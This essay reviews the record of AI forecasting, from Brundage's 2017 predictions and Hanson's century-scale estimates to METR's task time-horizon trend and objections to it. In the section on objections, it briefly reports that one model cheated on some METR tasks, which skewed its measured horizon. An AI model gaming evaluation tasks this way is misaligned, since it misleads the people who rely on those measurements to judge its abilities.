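Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published forecasts for 2017 with a probability for each, and checked them a year later. He gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of 2017. He had proposed in advance that, to meet this standard, machines should beat the average person, and compete with teams of people, on about seven of ten benchmarks that experts would suggest.

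Brundage (2018) marked the forecast false in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*. He cited problems with noise, accents and several people talking at once, but did not ask any experts to name the ten benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks would have mattered, because machines had already beaten paid transcribers on clean read speech. His verdict is reasonable given the broad phrase "essentially solved", and overlapping speech is still a weak point nine years later. He thought he had relied too much on one optimistic expert in a field he did not know well.

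His overall result was a Brier score of 0.22. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), the score is

Brier score = average of (p − o)² over all forecasts

so lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The speech forecast cost him 0.6² = 0.36. Seven of the 11 forecasts he could score came true.

The best forecast extrapolated a trend. Brundage had plotted how well the best program played a set of Atari video games, on a scale where 100% matches a professional game tester. The median score across the games was around 150% in 2016, and he gave an 80% chance that it would be between 300% and 500% by the end of 2017. A new system reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than its predecessors, and the best system with resources comparable to theirs reached only 223%. The trend held because developers used more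 computing power, just as progress along the power laws for data and computing depends on adding more of each, so a forecaster who considered only better methods would have got 2017 wrong.

### Hammond's 90% and Hanson's centuries

Kristian Hammond, a founder of Narrative Science, told the *New York Times* in 2011 that a computer program would win a Pulitzer Prize within five years, but none did. In 2012 he told *Wired* that in 15 years computers would write more than 90% of news. That forecast runs until 2027.

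The best measurement so far is far below the forecast. In *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues ran a detector over 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. About 9% were partly or wholly machine-written, with higher shares at small local papers and in weather reports. The team checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Two members of the team run the company that makes the detector, so an outside check would be useful, but even a large error would still mean that people wrote most of the articles.

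The detector looks for the style of language models, so it would probably miss the template stories that Hammond's company sold, because a person wrote their sentences. The Associated Press alone was publishing thousands of such earnings reports a quarter. Hammond also expected most of the growth to come from events no reporter covers, such as children's baseball games, so his 90% did not mean that nine in ten reporters would lose their work. The share is much higher across the whole web. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that about half of new English-language web articles were machine-written, though many of those are product guides rather than news. Hammond's forecast was still far too high for any count limited to the kind of articles a newspaper publishes.

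Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, erred in the opposite direction. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson describes returning to a conference in his old field and asking himself, and then colleagues with twenty years' experience, how much of the distance to human ability their fields had covered in that time. Most said 5% to 10%, with no acceleration. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the time remaining is

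years left = 20 × (1 − f) / f

which is 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson kept adding answers for years. Claire Cardie, who works on language processing, said 20% in 2013, which leaves 80 years at the same pace. Henry Kautz said 10% for language in 2016, but with noticeable acceleration over the previous five years. At Hanson's pace, language processing should have covered another 4% to 7% of the distance to human parity between 2012 and 2026. In those 14 years, machines went from writing unusable captions to writing news articles that readers could not tell from real ones. The conference demonstration that had impressed Hanson most generated sentences about short videos, and judges found 27% of the sentences true.

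His method had two advantages over Howard's. He asked about fields as people had defined them twenty years earlier, so nobody could change the goal to fit what machines had since learned to do, and he asked specialists about their own area. AI Impacts thought the idea good enough to include a version of it in its 2016 survey. But "5% of the way" has no unit. An expert who says it is probably counting the problems that remain, and a single new method can solve many of them at once. His forecast then extrapolated from these vague impressions in a straight line to get a date.

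The optimists based their forecasts on numbers but overestimated what those numbers meant. Howard's date for captions was about nine years too early and Shakirov's date for stories about four, whereas a steady continuation of the experts' impressions would have been wrong by decades or more. The optimists compare less well on general human-level ability. Shakirov's argument about reasoning implies a date of mid-2018, which passed without that ability being reached, while the century that Hanson forecast is not yet over.

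### How benchmarks usually behave

A single forecast can be right by luck, so larger collections of benchmarks are a better guide to which trends can safely be extrapolated. Simon Ott, Adriano Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence*, gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. A large fraction quickly approached saturation, and many others were never widely used. Progress also came in bursts that could not be predicted from earlier scores. For example, extending a line through the results of the two previous ImageNet contests would not have predicted AlexNet's winning score in 2012.

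Machines have also needed less and less time to reach the human score on a new test. Douwe Kiela and colleagues at Facebook pointed this out in 2020 when they launched Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions that are meant to make current models fail. Machines took about 18 years on the handwritten digits of MNIST, about six on ImageNet and about one on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018. This is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, partly because models could already handle much of GLUE's material when it was designed and so needed less improvement. The human score on GLUE also came from crowd workers with brief training, and people are more likely to remember the tests on which machines reached the human score quickly.

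AI Impacts instead measured how long machines spent within the human range on ImageNet. By its count, image classifiers needed over 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and then only three to pass a trained one. Someone who waited for machines to beat beginners before worrying about experts would have had three years' notice. Shakirov had applied the same three years to reasoning, which assumes that the human range is about equally wide for every task. But chess programs took more than four decades to go from beginner level to surpassing the world champion.

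### Schrittwieser's exponential

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind, published the post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. It revived the claim that people fail to see exponential progress, this time with a better measure. He compared reactions to AI with the first weeks of the Covid pandemic, when people looked at the small number of cases and ignored the growth rate. He wrote that people similarly see AI make mistakes at programming and conclude that it will never do the job.

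His main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to people and to models. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it paid the people extra for speed or success and took a kind of average of the successful times, the geometric mean, as a task's length. A curve then relates a model's chance of success to the length t:

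P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here k describes how quickly success falls off with task length, and H, the model's 50% time horizon, is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish much faster than people. An eight-hour horizon also refers to tasks that take a newcomer eight hours, and an employee who already knows the program would need less time.

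GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes in early 2025. That is a 1,500-fold rise in six years, or a doubling about every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has not used an S-curve because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing.

Schrittwieser extended this trend and a similar one on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. He predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027.

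GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would bring the horizon to 6.6 hours by the end of June 2026, and doubling every four months would bring it to almost 15. Actual horizons grew faster than either projection. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tabulates METR's data, lists 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 17.4 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April. The plausible range for Mythos, 8.5 to 55 hours, is entirely above an eight-hour working day.

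The first prediction came true at a 50% success rate. It failed at 80%, which is closer to what an employer would want, because the horizons were only 70 minutes and 3.1 hours. The second prediction came true ahead of schedule on the test he had used. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval. GDPval tasks come with complete instructions and end with one finished document, and Hong's test with ordinary office tasks had a much less favourable result. The deadline for the third prediction is still a year away.

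### Forecasts that were too slow in 2026

METR's trend became steeper after Schrittwieser wrote. Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days for models since 2023, which is sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January revision, put growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing and could no longer grow faster than the rest.

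That slowdown had not happened by November, when METR published a new, harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

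In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the figure for the end of 2026. The old trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24, with a 20% chance of more than about 40, roughly a working week. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought that forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If that report is right, her first median was too low and her second guess has so far been too high, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

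A narrower forecast, from a project called Think Fast, missed by more. Researchers measured how long a task models can do without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this time horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

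### Objections to the METR trend

Exponential growth in task length is exponential progress in ability only if each doubling is an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that the steps are unequal. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could explain some of the rapid growth of 2024, when the leading models crossed the easy stretch, but not the growth since then. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of degrees Celsius, so nobody can settle whether ability itself is growing exponentially. METR's numbers can still be used to make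 testable forecasts.

The measurements have also become unreliable for the longest time horizons. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some of the tasks, so its time horizon depends on how those attempts are scored. METR (2026) estimates 11 hours if they count as failures, 71 if they are excluded and over 270 if they count as successes, but considers none of these estimates reliable.

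METR's estimate of the doubling time has held up better than its estimates of individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The analysis did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

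The most practically important objection is that real work differs from test tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI* asked in 2025 why people still wrote their own emails if models could do hour-long tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures from inside the companies to calculate that, at 80% success, the horizon on work OpenAI's staff actually gave their models was about 33 times shorter than the METR trend implies for the same models, and at Google 41 times shorter. For the leading models of September, he gets 26.7 hours from the trend and, by the ratio he states, about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

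The 26.7 hours was converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured, and some tasks that staff hand over may be impossible for anyone. But 12 minutes is also far below the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Mythos at the same success rate. If the ratio stays at 33, which is five doublings, real work would follow the test tasks with a delay of about a year and a half at the current pace, and Schrittwieser would be wrong only about the date. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a different growth rate.

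METR's November tasks included some that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The models also designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on that task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.
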